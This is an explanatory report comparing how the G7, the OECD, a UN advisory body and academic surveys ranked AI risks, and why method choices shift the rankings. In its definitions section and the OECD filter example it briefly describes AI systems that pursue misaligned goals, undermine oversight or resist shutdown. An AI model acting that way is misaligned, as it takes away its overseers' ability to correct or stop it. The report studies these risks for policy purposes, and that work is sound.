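# How intergovernmental expert surveys rank AI risks, and why the rankings differ

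## What a ranking of AI risks is and how one is made

A ranking of AI risks puts the harms that artificial intelligence might cause in order, by a measure such as severity, probability or concern. Governments, international organisations and research groups draw up these rankings because money and attention are limited and the list of possible harms is long. One catalogue, the MIT AI Risk Repository, brings together 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Since 2023 several bodies have asked experts to rank such risks, and the experts have put different risks at the top.

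In May 2024 an advisory body of the United Nations had 348 experts polled for its report *Governing AI for Humanity*. More of them were worried about damage to information integrity, such as disinformation and impersonation, than about any other harm on the list. That November the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published ten priority risks in *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024). The report's summary lists AI-assisted cyberattacks first, but the list may not be in order of priority. In late 2025 Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These experts gave "dangerous capabilities" the highest expected severity, nearly tied with two other risks.

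AI developed quickly between these surveys, so timing could explain some of the difference, but not all of it. Saeri and colleagues got a different top risk from the same panel in the same study when they also asked it to pick the three risks that concerned it most. Weapons and cyberattacks then ranked first.

### Six choices behind every ranking

In a survey ranking, each of n respondents gives every risk a score. A rule f combines the n scores for a risk r into one number, S(r) = f(x₁(r), …, xₙ(r)), and the ranking lists the risks from the largest S to the smallest. The organisers must first decide who the respondents are, which risks to list, what the score x measures, what period it covers, what respondents should assume about future safeguards, and which rule f to use. Each of these choices can change the ranking even if no respondent's views about AI change.

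Making a ranking starts with choosing a panel, and who is on it can affect the result. A malware specialist, for example, will probably rate AI-enabled cyberattacks higher than a labour economist would. The UN's organisers drew on their own networks and kept inviting people from under-represented regions while the poll was running. Saeri and colleagues required at least two years in a relevant role or three research contributions, and 79% of their sample came from Europe or North America. They also let experts rate severity only in areas where they had relevant knowledge, so each risk's score comes from between 34 and 163 people, and two risks ranked next to each other may have been rated by partly different people. The study acknowledges that specialists may also be unusually worried about their own specialty. In the questionnaire behind the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial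 Intelligence (AI)* (2023), the respondents were the members of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, rather than individual experts.

The taxonomy, meaning the list of risk categories and their definitions, determines which risks can rank first. The UN list sorts deliberate misuse mainly by who does it, so a cyberattack by a criminal gang falls under malicious use by non-state actors, along with terrorism. The 24-category list in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the companion page to the 2025 study, sorts misuse by what people do with the AI, so the same attack shares a category with weapons development. Some MIT categories, such as "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure", are conditions that make other harms more likely rather than harms in themselves, so an expert who fears that an AI race will end in a bioweapon disaster can reasonably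 count that disaster under two headings. Surveys can also ask for risks without providing a list. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, researchers wrote their own answers to "What worries you most about AI?" Somebody then has to group the answers, which also requires a taxonomy.

A ranking may depend most on what respondents are asked to judge. In an invented example, AI-assisted bioterrorism has a 1% chance of killing a million people, and AI errors in hospitals have a 90% chance of killing 5,000. Bioterrorism ranks first by severity, while medical error ranks first by probability. Bioterrorism also ranks first by expected deaths, which are probability multiplied by severity, with 10,000 against 4,500. Respondents asked to rate their "concern" may use any of these measures or none of them.

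The UN poll asked respondents how concerned they were that harms "will become substantially more serious and/or widespread in the next 18 months". The question is about change, so someone who thinks biased hiring software is already doing terrible damage, but at a steady rate, should answer "not concerned". The OECD's expert survey, which began in August 2023, asked respondents to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was for governments to focus on an item. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024), they weighed the size of its impact and its probability together, so a high score doesn't show whether the expert had a likely harm in mind or a huge one. A separate actionability score covered how much difference a group of like-minded countries could make if the political will existed.

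Most of these surveys collect ratings and derive the ranking from them, because ranking items directly can be difficult. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) asked European experts to rank AI governance issues. Some found this difficult and considered many of the options equal, and the researchers dropped ranking questions from the next round. With ratings, experts don't have to order risks they consider equal, but the resulting ranking can hide how close the risks are, since a difference of a hundredth of a point still puts one above another.

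Rankings also depend on the time horizon, because short horizons favour harms that have already begun. A flood of deepfakes before an election could happen within 18 months, but a slow slide into dependence on AI for major decisions would probably take longer. The UN poll covered the next 18 months and the 2025 study the next five years, while the OECD suggested 10 to 20 years for its actionability score.

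A survey needs to state what future safeguards experts should assume. An expert who expects AI companies to block requests for help with pathogens will rate biological misuse lower than one who doesn't, even if they agree about everything else. Saeri and colleagues collected severity estimates for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as now and add no AI-specific protections. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, and they accept that experts may have pictured different policies. The UN's question didn't mention safeguards, so each respondent made their own assumption. Forecasts can also depend on how fast AI advances. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave different estimates for slow and rapid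 progress.

The last step is to aggregate the experts' answers into one result. Counting how many experts are worried favors a risk like AI-assisted fraud, which may worry nearly everyone a little, whereas averaging their scores can move loss of control up the ranking if a minority gives it an extreme score. The UN highlighted the share of respondents who were "concerned" or "very concerned", while the 2025 study averaged its severity estimates.

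### Surveys, written assessments and mandates

Some documents name priority risks without ranking them. In a survey, the ranking is calculated from people's answers. In a written assessment, authors read the evidence, debate it and agree on a text. In a mandate, political leaders or member states decide what an institution should work on.

The best-known written assessment is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition was written by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). World leaders called for the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on a draft, but the writers had full discretion over the content. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any one contributor or government. The writers did not score the risks on a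 common scale. The chapters cover malicious use, then malfunctions, then systemic risks, but this order is not a ranking.

Such a document is easily misread as a ranking, because it can leave out risks for reasons other than their importance. The 2026 edition omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, all of which the 2025 edition covered. It covers only risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, a narrower scope chosen partly to complement a new UN scientific panel, not because the omitted harms were found to matter less.

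A mandate sets the priorities before anyone gathers evidence. In September 2023, the G7 digital and technology ministers endorsed an OECD stocktaking of the risks and opportunities of generative AI, which they described as "based on priorities highlighted in the G7 Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué" (G7, 2023). A topic can enter a communiqué because experts fear it or because the seven governments could agree on wording about it.

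Only a survey gives a ranking in the strict sense, which requires one measure for comparing any two risks and a stated rule that others can reapply. The data from the 2025 study are public, so a sceptic can replace the mean with the median and see whether the order changes, which isn't possible with a chapter or a communiqué.

This doesn't make surveys better evidence than assessments. People writing an assessment can weigh the quality of an experiment, or explain that two risks are too different to compare, while a survey respondent has to give a number. Surveys also rank opinions. Saeri and colleagues say their own probabilities "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

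Real exercises often mix the three. The UN advisory body had terms of reference from the Secretary-General, wrote its own analysis and commissioned a poll. The OECD's ten priority risks draw on research and the insights of its expert group, so they are closer to a written assessment than to a survey result.

### The Delphi method

Most surveys question each person once. The Delphi method questions the same panel several times and lets its members learn from one another without meeting. It usually goes like this:

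1. The organisers recruit a panel, fix the list of items and the scales, and ideally try them out on a few people.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The others never learn who wrote what.
3. The organisers send everyone a summary of the group's answers, often as a chart, together with the reasons, stripped of names. This is the "controlled feedback" of the textbooks.
4. The experts answer again. They may revise their scores or keep them.
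5. The organisers repeat the feedback and the questions for a set number of rounds, or until answers stop moving, and then aggregate the last set.

Anonymity is meant to reduce the influence of status. A junior researcher may hesitate to contradict a famous professor in a meeting, but on an anonymous form the researcher judges the professor's argument without knowing whose it is. Exchanging reasons can clear up misunderstandings. Two experts may disagree about "loss of control" only because one is picturing a robot uprising and the other a trading program that nobody can switch off. Reading each other's explanations can resolve such disagreements, and those that remain are more likely to be real.

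This feedback is also the method's weak point. Seeing where the group stands may teach an expert something or simply nudge them towards the middle, and readers can't tell which happened from the final scores alone. If experts give written reasons, readers can check whether those who changed their scores had an argument for doing so. Researchers also need to say what they count as agreement. For ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to be exactly at the median. They set no such threshold for severity, where each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm.

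Some Delphi studies, called Policy Delphis, map the disagreements on a question that has no single right answer instead of seeking consensus. Ojanen and colleagues ran one in 2024 with 29 European experts over two rounds. They let new people join in the second round and did not show the panel the first-round results in full. Both choices would be flaws in a study seeking consensus, but they suited one meant to collect a wide range of views.

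### Misalignment, loss of control and dangerous capabilities

Three terms from AI safety recur in these surveys, and their overlap makes the results harder to read.

Misalignment means that an AI system acts on goals that conflict with those of its designers or users, or with human values. It can arise unintentionally. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training.

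Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a situation in which a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They also separate active loss of control, where systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, where society relies on AI so heavily that human control weakens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that much of the literature never defines "control".

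Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Examples include skill at deception, cyberattacks or weapons design, and a system's ability to spread copies of itself.

In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control: a system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. Dangerous capabilities meet the first condition, misalignment is the usual source of the second, and loss of control is the outcome.

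Misalignment, dangerous capabilities and loss of control can also occur separately. A chatbot that threatens its users is misaligned but may be able to do very little. A model that obediently helps a terrorist design a pathogen has a dangerous capability but remains under somebody's control. A person could instruct a system to escape oversight, in which case control is lost even though the system is doing what it was told.

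Survey rankings are hard to compare when lists divide risks differently. An expert who fears an AI takeover would find one obvious category on the UN list, "unintended autonomous actions by AI systems", which includes loss of human control among its examples. The MIT list has no category called loss of control. The expert could place the same fear under AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities or, in its passive form, loss of human agency. The MIT list's definition of dangerous capabilities includes harm from both malicious people and misaligned systems, so readers can't tell from a high ranking whether experts were worried about misalignment.

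### The exercises compared

The table sets out the main exercises, with the safety report included for contrast.

| Body or authors | Year | Who answered | Subject of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7, through the OECD | 2023 | G7 members | Opportunities and challenges of generative AI |
| OECD Expert Group on AI Futures | 2023 | Members of the expert group | Importance and actionability of 131 items, 43 of them risks |
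| United Nations advisory body | 2024 | 348 experts from 68 countries | Concern that each of 14 kinds of harm will worsen within 18 months |
| Saeri and colleagues | 2025 | 272 experts from 37 countries | Severity of 24 risks over five years, under two safeguard scenarios |
| Bengio and colleagues | 2026 | No panel; a written assessment | None |
| Responsible AI UK | – | AI researchers | An open question about their greatest worry |
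| Forecasting Research Institute | – | Experts making forecasts | Chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, under slow and rapid AI progress |

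## The G7 questionnaire of 2023

The G7's questionnaire on generative AI was the earliest of these surveys and had the smallest panel. Governments answered it a few weeks after their leaders had listed the AI topics they wanted to discuss. Disinformation, which was already on the leaders' list, ranked first in the answers.

### From the summit to the questionnaire

The leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May 2023. ChatGPT had been public for about six months, and creators were accusing AI companies of using their work without permission. In their final communiqué, the leaders saw a need to "immediately take stock of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI", meaning systems that produce text, images or music. They told their ministers to set up a working group, the Hiroshima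 AI Process, whose discussions "could include topics such as" governance, intellectual property (including copyright), transparency, foreign information manipulation (including disinformation) and responsible use.

The G7's digital ministers had named the same five topics three weeks earlier, in a declaration on 30 April, according to 上河辺 (2023), *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, an account of international AI rule-making for the Japanese foundation JIPDEC. The officials who had represented each country on AI in the preparatory talks for that ministers' meeting then formed the new working group, which first met on 31 May.

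Japan, which chaired the G7 in 2023, sent the questionnaire to the members in June and asked the OECD to analyse the answers. Canada's privacy commissioner later told parliament that the OECD had canvassed the G7's digital ministers, whereas Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023) credits the survey to the Japanese government, as 上河辺 does. The OECD's secretariat drafted its report in July and August from the working group's input, and the ministers endorsed it on 7 September. The answers therefore probably came from the delegations that had prepared the April meeting rather than from the ministers.

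Experts can report private fears, but an official filling in a form for another government gives a position that colleagues may have to defend in negotiations. Collecting one answer per member also hides disagreement within a government. In Japan, for example, the internal affairs ministry set up the working group with the Digital Agency and the economy ministry, and the privacy regulator is a separate body. These offices may not have agreed on which risk mattered most.

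### The order of the risks

上河辺 reports that every respondent named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion that comes with it, and that most named intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a website that publishes Canadian parliamentary debates, Canada's privacy commissioner placed disinformation and misinformation first and privacy third. The commissioner mentioned copyright between them and "exaggerated biases and discrimination" last, but gave neither an explicit place.

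On 25 October 2023, the commissioner repeated that disinformation had worried the ministers most and that privacy was third, and said this underscored the importance of protecting privacy (openparliament.ca, 2023). The commissioner therefore had a reason to cite the result, but the order also fits the Japanese account, which was not written to argue for privacy protection.

In their September statement, the G7 (2023) ministers listed the report's "key areas of concern across G7 members". The table compares their list with the commissioner's order and with the topics the leaders suggested in May.

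| Subject | Among the leaders' topics? | Place in the commissioner's account | Place in the ministers' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Yes | – | 1 |
| Disinformation | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Intellectual property | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| Privacy | No | 3 | 4 |
| Bias, or fairness | No | 4 | 5 |
| Security and safety | No | – | 6 |

If transparency is left out, the ministers' list is in the same order as the commissioner's. The ministers may have followed the order of the survey results, in which case security and safety came somewhere below bias. But they didn't call their list a ranking, and they added "amongst others", so listing security and safety last is weak evidence that governments cared least about safety.

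Misalignment and loss of control appear in none of the three lists. "Security and safety" could cover them, but it could equally mean stolen data, AI-assisted hacking or a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. A government worried about loss of control would have had to report it under the same heading as these much more ordinary failures.

If the form offered loss of control and no member picked it, the governments considered it less pressing than the options they chose. If it wasn't an option, the results don't show how they would have ranked it. The questionnaire's focus on generative AI also made that answer less likely, because it drew attention to the systems' outputs and training data, and so to issues such as disinformation, copyright and privacy. *Risks and Unknowns*, an OECD web page on generative AI, lists power-seeking and hidden sub-goals as longer-term concerns. Officials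 could have shared those concerns but left them out because they were asked to help plan only a few months of talks.

Besides risks, the ministers' summary of the report lists opportunities, including higher productivity, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis. Members also proposed joint projects, such as research on how to distinguish AI-assisted disinformation from other content.

### What a count of seven governments can show

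The published descriptions give the result as counts. All respondents named disinformation as a risk, and most named copyright and privacy. A risk's score is therefore the number of members that named it, out of seven, or out of eight if the European Union also replied. Members could evidently name several risks, since those that named copyright or privacy also named disinformation.

With seven respondents, each answer accounts for about 14 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points in the UN poll of 348 experts. A headline such as "86% of members are concerned about copyright" would mean that six of the seven governments named it.

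One government's change of mind could have erased copyright's lead over privacy, whatever the exact counts were. Among seven members, "most" means four, five or six, so copyright and privacy were at most two answers apart. Disinformation, which all seven named, was one to three answers ahead of copyright. If one government that had named copyright but not privacy had done the reverse, the gap between those two would have changed by two, turning a lead of two into a tie and a lead of one into a deficit of one. The same holds with eight members, where "most" means five, six or seven.

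The G7 questionnaire has no margin of error in the usual sense, because it went to the whole group rather than a sample. Its results are still uncertain, because the same government might have answered differently if another official or ministry had responded, or if the wording had been slightly different. In a panel this small, the other answers can't average out such differences.

A count also leaves out how serious each government considers a risk. In a hypothetical survey, seven governments each name five risks. All seven include disinformation but consider it the least serious of their five, while three include AI-assisted bioweapons and consider them the most serious. Disinformation ranks above bioweapons, by seven mentions to three. Every member can therefore name a risk that none of them considers the most serious.

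Counting how many governments named each risk suits the G7's own purpose. The OECD describes the questionnaire as an aid to discussions on "common policy priorities", and a chair who needs seven governments to sign one text wants to know which subjects they all care about. But the count is a poor guide to which risk would do the most damage, and it gives every government the same weight, whether or not any leading AI company operates under its laws.

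### Did the agenda shape the answers?

Of the leaders' five topics, disinformation and intellectual property are areas of harm, while governance, transparency and responsible use are closer to remedies. The two harms were the first two topics in the commissioner's order.

The match between the agenda and the answers is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the form had listed ten risks and members had ordered them at random, disinformation and copyright would have taken the top two places once in 45 times. Two good explanations both predict the match. The agenda may have shaped the answers, which would be a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how the same subject is presented. Or governments may already have been worried about disinformation and copyright, and put them first on the agenda and then on the form.

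The dates and the people involved suggest that the agenda influenced the answers. The topics were set before the questionnaire, and the delegations that probably answered it had prepared the meeting that set them. A government whose leader had just signed a communiqué mentioning disinformation would have looked odd leaving the subject out a month later, in a reply to the country that chaired the summit. The ministers also described the stocktaking as based on the communiqué's priorities. If the organisers drew the list of possible answers from those priorities too, the agenda could have influenced the results even if respondents had never read the communiqué.

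There is also evidence that the concerns were independent of the agenda. 上河辺 notes that Japan's privacy regulator cautioned OpenAI on 2 June 2023 about how it obtained sensitive personal data. A week later the Japanese government adopted an intellectual property plan that dealt with generative AI and copyright, and on 21 June the G7's privacy regulators issued a joint statement on the technology. These bodies had legal duties in the matter, so they had reason to be concerned regardless of the summit. Elections due in 2024 in Taiwan, the United States and the European Union separately made disinformation urgent.

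Privacy came third even though it wasn't one of the five topics, which suggests that members didn't merely repeat the leaders' list. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the same communiqué, according to Gulf Today, named fairness and respect for privacy among the values that should guide digital governance. Both privacy and bias therefore had a place in the text, though a less prominent one.

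Experts in the UN poll also ranked harms like disinformation first, and they had no communiqué to stay consistent with. The Hiroshima agenda is therefore unlikely to be the only reason disinformation came first in the G7 questionnaire. The UN poll is only a partial check, though, because it took place a year later, after the G7 had helped keep the subject in the news.

Better evidence would have to come from several places:

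- Government papers from before 30 April 2023 could show whether ministries already put disinformation and copyright ahead of other AI risks. If they did, the topic list recorded their concerns rather than creating them.
- Governments outside the G7 could answer the same form. A similar order from countries that had no part in the communiqué would count against an influence of the agenda.
- An experiment could measure the effect directly. Researchers would randomly divide a large number of officials in each government into two groups, remind one group of the leaders' topics and ask both which risks matter most. Any systematic difference between the groups would be the framing effect. Dividing the seven governments themselves wouldn't work, because a comparison of three answers with four could easily turn on one unusual country.
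- An open question, with no list of risks, would show what officials name unprompted, including whether anyone mentions loss of control.

The two explanations can both be partly right, and they may not apply equally to every ranking. Disinformation would probably have ranked high under almost any procedure, since every member named it and a very different panel later agreed. The rankings below it are much less robust. If the agenda influenced even one government's answers, that could have been enough to put copyright above privacy.

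The topics gained authority as they passed from one document to the next. In May, the G7 leaders said the working group "could" discuss them. By September, the G7 ministers were presenting a range of risks "identified as priorities" in an OECD report, and in December the G7 (2023) ministers acknowledged that report as input to their code of conduct for AI developers. The survey was a consultation among the governments that had chosen the topics, but someone who reads only the later statements could take it for independent confirmation that they had chosen the right ones.

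### A snapshot of early 2023

The OECD cautioned that the results were "a snapshot in time", indicative of trends from the first half of 2023 in a fast-moving field. The governments replied when generative AI mostly meant a program that answered a prompt with text or a picture. A person had to request a fake photograph and post it, so the obvious dangers lay in what people would do with the output. Officials had seen little by June 2023 of AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, which raise different questions, including whether anyone can stop them.

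Because the answers date from 2023, they are of limited use in comparisons with later surveys. If a later survey ranks loss of control above copyright, governments may have changed their priorities, but the survey may also have asked different people about a wider range of AI systems. Distinguishing these explanations would require the same G7 members to answer the same questionnaire again.

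## The OECD survey on future AI risks

In August 2023, while its staff were still writing up the G7's answers, the OECD began its own survey. It surveyed individual experts rather than governments about what AI might do in the future, so misalignment was more likely to come up. The ten priority risks that the OECD published in November 2024 include "misaligned objectives", but it is much harder to find out how highly the experts scored that risk.

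### The Expert Group on AI Futures

The respondents belonged to the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which first met on 13 July 2023. The OECD counted 54 members at the time and more than 65 by June 2024. The first 54 came from at least 21 countries and from government, business, universities and civil society. The co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official.

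The people at the first meeting had very different worries about AI. Yoshua Bengio and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had both warned publicly about human extinction. Daniel Leufer of Access Now and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum came from organisations that campaign on digital rights and privacy. OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft each had an employee there. The OECD noted that members differed over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed human intelligence across a broad range of tasks, and over how much attention existential risks deserve compared with the harms of narrower systems. They agreed that nobody should force a consensus.

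The group was not a random sample of AI experts, so its average scores describe only its members' opinions. It was also small. If 54 people answered, one member changing a score from 5 to 10 would raise an item's average by 0.09 points, enough to reorder nearly tied items. Some members also worked on other assessments of AI risk. Bengio, for example, leads the *International AI Safety Report*, so any agreement between that report and the OECD's list comes partly from the same people contributing to both.

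### Two scores for each item

The survey was a planning tool. At the first meeting, the OECD proposed to take stock of possible risks, benefits and policies, then choose which ones the group would work on in the coming year. Later work would include scenarios, a search for gaps in existing policy and recommendations to governments.

OECD staff compiled the list of items from their own research and earlier events. Members then suggested changes and checked the entries, so the panel helped write the taxonomy it would score. The final list had 131 items, which the OECD divides into 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. Members scored each item for importance and actionability, so completing the form required 262 judgments. Some members complained about the length. If everyone saw the items in the same order, those near the end probably got the least thought.

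To give the numbers a shared meaning, the OECD attached descriptions to some points on each scale:

| Score | Importance | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "In no way important" | Governments have no meaningful way to act, even together |
| 2 | Marginal | – |
| 4 | Somewhat important | – |
| 5 | – | Like-minded governments have some influence, but success may be partial, uncertain or unusually costly |
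| 6 | Important, but not among the most important | – |
| 8 | "Among the most important issues" | – |
| 10 | "The most important issue" | Like-minded governments are nearly certain to remove the risk almost entirely |

Members could read the top of the importance scale in two ways. Taken literally, a 10 means that governments have no more important issue, so a member would have to place the risk above war and climate change and could give only one 10. Another member might compare the items only with each other and give several 10s. These two members could agree about every risk and still produce different averages.

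The importance score merges a risk's probability with its impact, and it also depends on whether members see the risk as a matter for governments, because the question was how important it is "that governments focus on this item". A serious problem could therefore get a low score if companies have every reason to fix it themselves. A member might also give a low importance score to a problem that governments can't do anything about, and would then mark it down again for actionability, although the OECD wanted to keep the two separate.

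The horizon of 10 to 20 years applied only to actionability. The instructions for importance gave no period, so one member could have scored the dangers of 2025 and another those of 2050.

### The quadrants and the filter

The OECD plotted every item on a chart with importance on one axis and actionability on the other. This gave four quadrants, three of which it later renamed:

| Importance | Actionability | Original name | Later name |
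|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low-hanging fruit | Policy opportunities |
| High | Low | Dedicated attention needed | Heightened attention needed |
| Low | High | Nice to haves | Unchanged |
| Low | Low | Not worth it | Not high priority |

Renaming the quadrants did not change which items were in each, but the new names are less misleading. The old name "Low-hanging fruit" implied that action would be easy, although a risk can get a middling actionability score even if acting on it would be very expensive. "Not worth it" sounded like advice to ignore a risk that members may have considered somewhat important.

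The OECD used a stricter filter for its scenarios. Hamish Hobbs of its Strategic Foresight Unit said the staff took the 20% of items with the highest importance and kept those that were also in the top half of the actionability scale. A fifth of the 131 items is about 26, and a fifth of the 43 risks alone is about nine.

An invented example shows what the filter does. Suppose that an item needs at least 7.5 for importance to be in the top 20%, and at least 5 for actionability:

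| Invented risk | Importance | Actionability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that resist being shut down | 9 | 3 | Drops out |
| AI-assisted attacks on hospital computers | 8 | 7 | Stays in |
| Unlabelled AI-generated advertising | 5 | 9 | Drops out |

The scenarios would leave out resistance to shutdown, even though the panel considered it the most important of the three risks. Members might have given it a 3 because nobody has a reliable technical solution, or because like-minded countries can't control what other countries build, but it would be left out either way.

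The filter is reasonable if the aim is to give governments scenarios they can act on. But it judges risks by what governments can do now, and that can change. A risk that governments can't reduce today may be the one where research funding would help most, and the filter removes it before anyone discusses the research.

From the items that passed, the OECD drew six undesirable futures:

- Nobody governs high-risk models and applications.
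- The technical tools for safe and ethical AI are missing.
- Malicious actors frequently misuse AI.
- International competition drives a race to the bottom on safety and prevents shared rules.
- The benefits of AI go to a select few.
- AI concentrates power in harmful ways.

The list does not name misalignment or loss of control, though the lack of technical tools comes close. The actionability filter may have removed both risks, or the staff may have merged them into broader themes. Only the item scores could show which happened, and the OECD left them out of its summary of the September 2023 meeting because more responses had come in after the meeting.

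### Disagreement behind the averages

An average can hide a split panel, so the OECD also calculated a measure of variance for each item. The usual formula, for n scores x₁ to xₙ with mean m, is

variance = [(x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²] / n

If four members all rate a risk 8, the mean is 8 and the variance is 0. If three rate another risk 10 and one rates it 2, the mean is still 8, but the variance is 12. The two risks would have the same rank, although one member considers the second marginal. On the actionability scale, a panel that splits evenly between 1 and 9 has a mean of 5, which puts the item right at the filter's cutoff even though every member rated it far from 5.

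Members proposed that the OECD follow up on these disagreements by discussing the items with high variance, or by using the Oxford Process, in which scholars debate a controversy until they agree on a fair description of their disagreement. They also suggested asking the group the same questions again later to see whether anyone's opinion had changed, which the OECD promised only to consider.

A second round would have made the survey more like a Delphi study. The OECD presented early results in September 2023 and kept accepting answers, so people who replied late could have known how others had scored. Those scores could have influenced them, as in a Delphi round, but without the written exchange of reasons.

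Loss of control was one of the disputed subjects. In June 2024, Rossi presented ideas for the group's second year, including helping policymakers understand the different sides of the debate over loss of control. According to the OECD's account of the discussion that followed, several members wanted a separate programme of work on AGI, covering alignment and the risk that people would struggle to keep control. Several others thought AGI already got too much attention. One argued that big technology companies often drive the discussion to attract funding, and another wanted to start from the risks with the best empirical support. When members disagree this much about a subject, its average importance score could easily be one that few of them would defend.

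According to the OECD (2025), members were still asking that November how publications could reflect their disagreements, and one expert suggested showing the distribution of answers instead of relying on consensus. By then the group was planning its next projects, including work on agentic AI, and hearing the first results of a separate OECD survey on risk thresholds.

### From 43 risks to ten

By June 2024, the 43 risks had shrunk to 38 and the 67 solutions had become 66 policy options, while the number of benefits was still 21. The OECD gave these totals without explaining the changes. Staff may have dropped five risks or merged some that overlapped. If they merged two risks that the panel had scored 8 and 6, the combined risk would have no score from the panel.

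The OECD had at first planned two reports, one of them on solutions and governance, and had said that they would contain the final survey results. Instead it published a single report, on 14 November 2024, covering risks, benefits and policies together. The OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a blog post about the report, numbers the ten risks as follows:

1. Sophisticated cyber threats
2. Manipulation and disinformation
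3. Competitive race dynamics
4. Misaligned objectives
5. Excessive power concentration
6. AI incidents and disasters in critical systems
7. Invasive surveillance and privacy invasions
8. Governments' inability to keep up with technological change
9. Opacity and accountability issues
10. Exacerbation of inequality

The numbers look like ranks, but neither the blog post nor the report's abstract gives scores or variances or explains the order. Importance may have determined which risks made the list, since Rossi had told the group in June that the report would prioritise the "top 10 most important items" of each kind. That doesn't show that the ten are in order of importance.

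Small differences between the OECD abstract and the blog post suggest that the ten risks may not be listed in order of importance. The abstract gives five of them as examples: cyberattacks, manipulation, concentration of power, incidents in critical systems and inequality. These are numbers 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 in the blog post, and a summary of a ranking would be unlikely to skip the third and fourth places and include the last. The abstract also puts investment in AI safety before risk management, while the blog post has those two policies the other way round. This is weak evidence, since the abstract may simply give a varied set of examples. Still, neither text supports a headline such as "OECD experts rank cyberattacks as the top AI risk".

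The list draws on research as well as the survey scores. Members commented on a draft of the report, the secretariat incorporated their comments, and the draft then went to government delegates in the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance. At any of these stages, someone could have moved a risk up or down, or reworded it, for reasons unrelated to the survey.

The OECD's ten risks are unranked, but they can be compared with the G7's concerns of a year earlier. Both lists include disinformation and privacy. The OECD's list omits copyright, which most G7 members had named, and adds race dynamics, misaligned objectives and concentration of power. Either the OECD survey's wider subject or its different panel could explain these differences. Governments negotiating over generative AI face pressure from creators, and experts thinking 20 years ahead may expect courts and legislators to have settled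 copyright by then.

### How misaligned objectives made the list

The OECD attributes misaligned objectives to the difficulty of specifying an AI system's objectives in a way that fully matches what people intend and value. Its example is software that reviews CVs, which learns from a company's past hiring decisions and may repeat any discrimination in them. The OECD adds that misalignment could lead to harmful decisions as AI becomes more autonomous, "including possible catastrophic consequences".

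The CV software fits the definition of misalignment. The company wanted good employees, but the system learned to pick people who resembled those hired before, which is the same kind of error as in the coin experiment. In other surveys, however, an expert would classify this harm as bias or discrimination. An auditor can detect it by comparing the software's decisions for different groups of applicants, and the company can stop using the software. A catastrophe would require a much more capable system, and probably one that people could no longer correct.

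The heading therefore covers both discrimination against job applicants, which already happens, and human extinction, which might happen. If the survey item was equally broad, members worried about either harm could have given it a 9. That breadth may have helped misaligned objectives make the list of ten by winning support from people who agreed on little else, so their inclusion is poor evidence that the group feared an AI takeover.

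The blog post's introduction makes the narrower reading more natural. In it, the OECD writes that all ten risks "are present today", although the report is about the future. That description is true of biased CV screening but not of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

It is also unclear how misalignment got onto the list of ten risks. The six undesirable futures came from items that passed the actionability filter, and misalignment isn't named among them. Rossi described the ten risks in terms of importance alone. Misalignment may have scored high on importance but low on actionability (for example, 9 and 3). Or it may have scored high on both, but the staff had covered it under "technical tools" in the earlier exercise.

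### The members' criticisms

At the September 2023 meeting, members who had taken the survey warned that readers might mistake low actionability for low priority, when it means only that action looks difficult. The OECD agreed to make this clear in its reports. The clarification helps readers interpret the chart, but it doesn't restore risks that the filter has already removed from the scenarios.

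Some experts suspected that familiar ideas had scored too well. They argued that people favour what they know and that AI safety is something people can grasp, which might explain why some answers in that area "appeared stronger". They thought the same bias might explain why risks scored somewhat higher than benefits. These remarks are among the few public clues to the results, along with the OECD summary's mention of particular convergence on controlling dangerous models while limiting concentrations of power.

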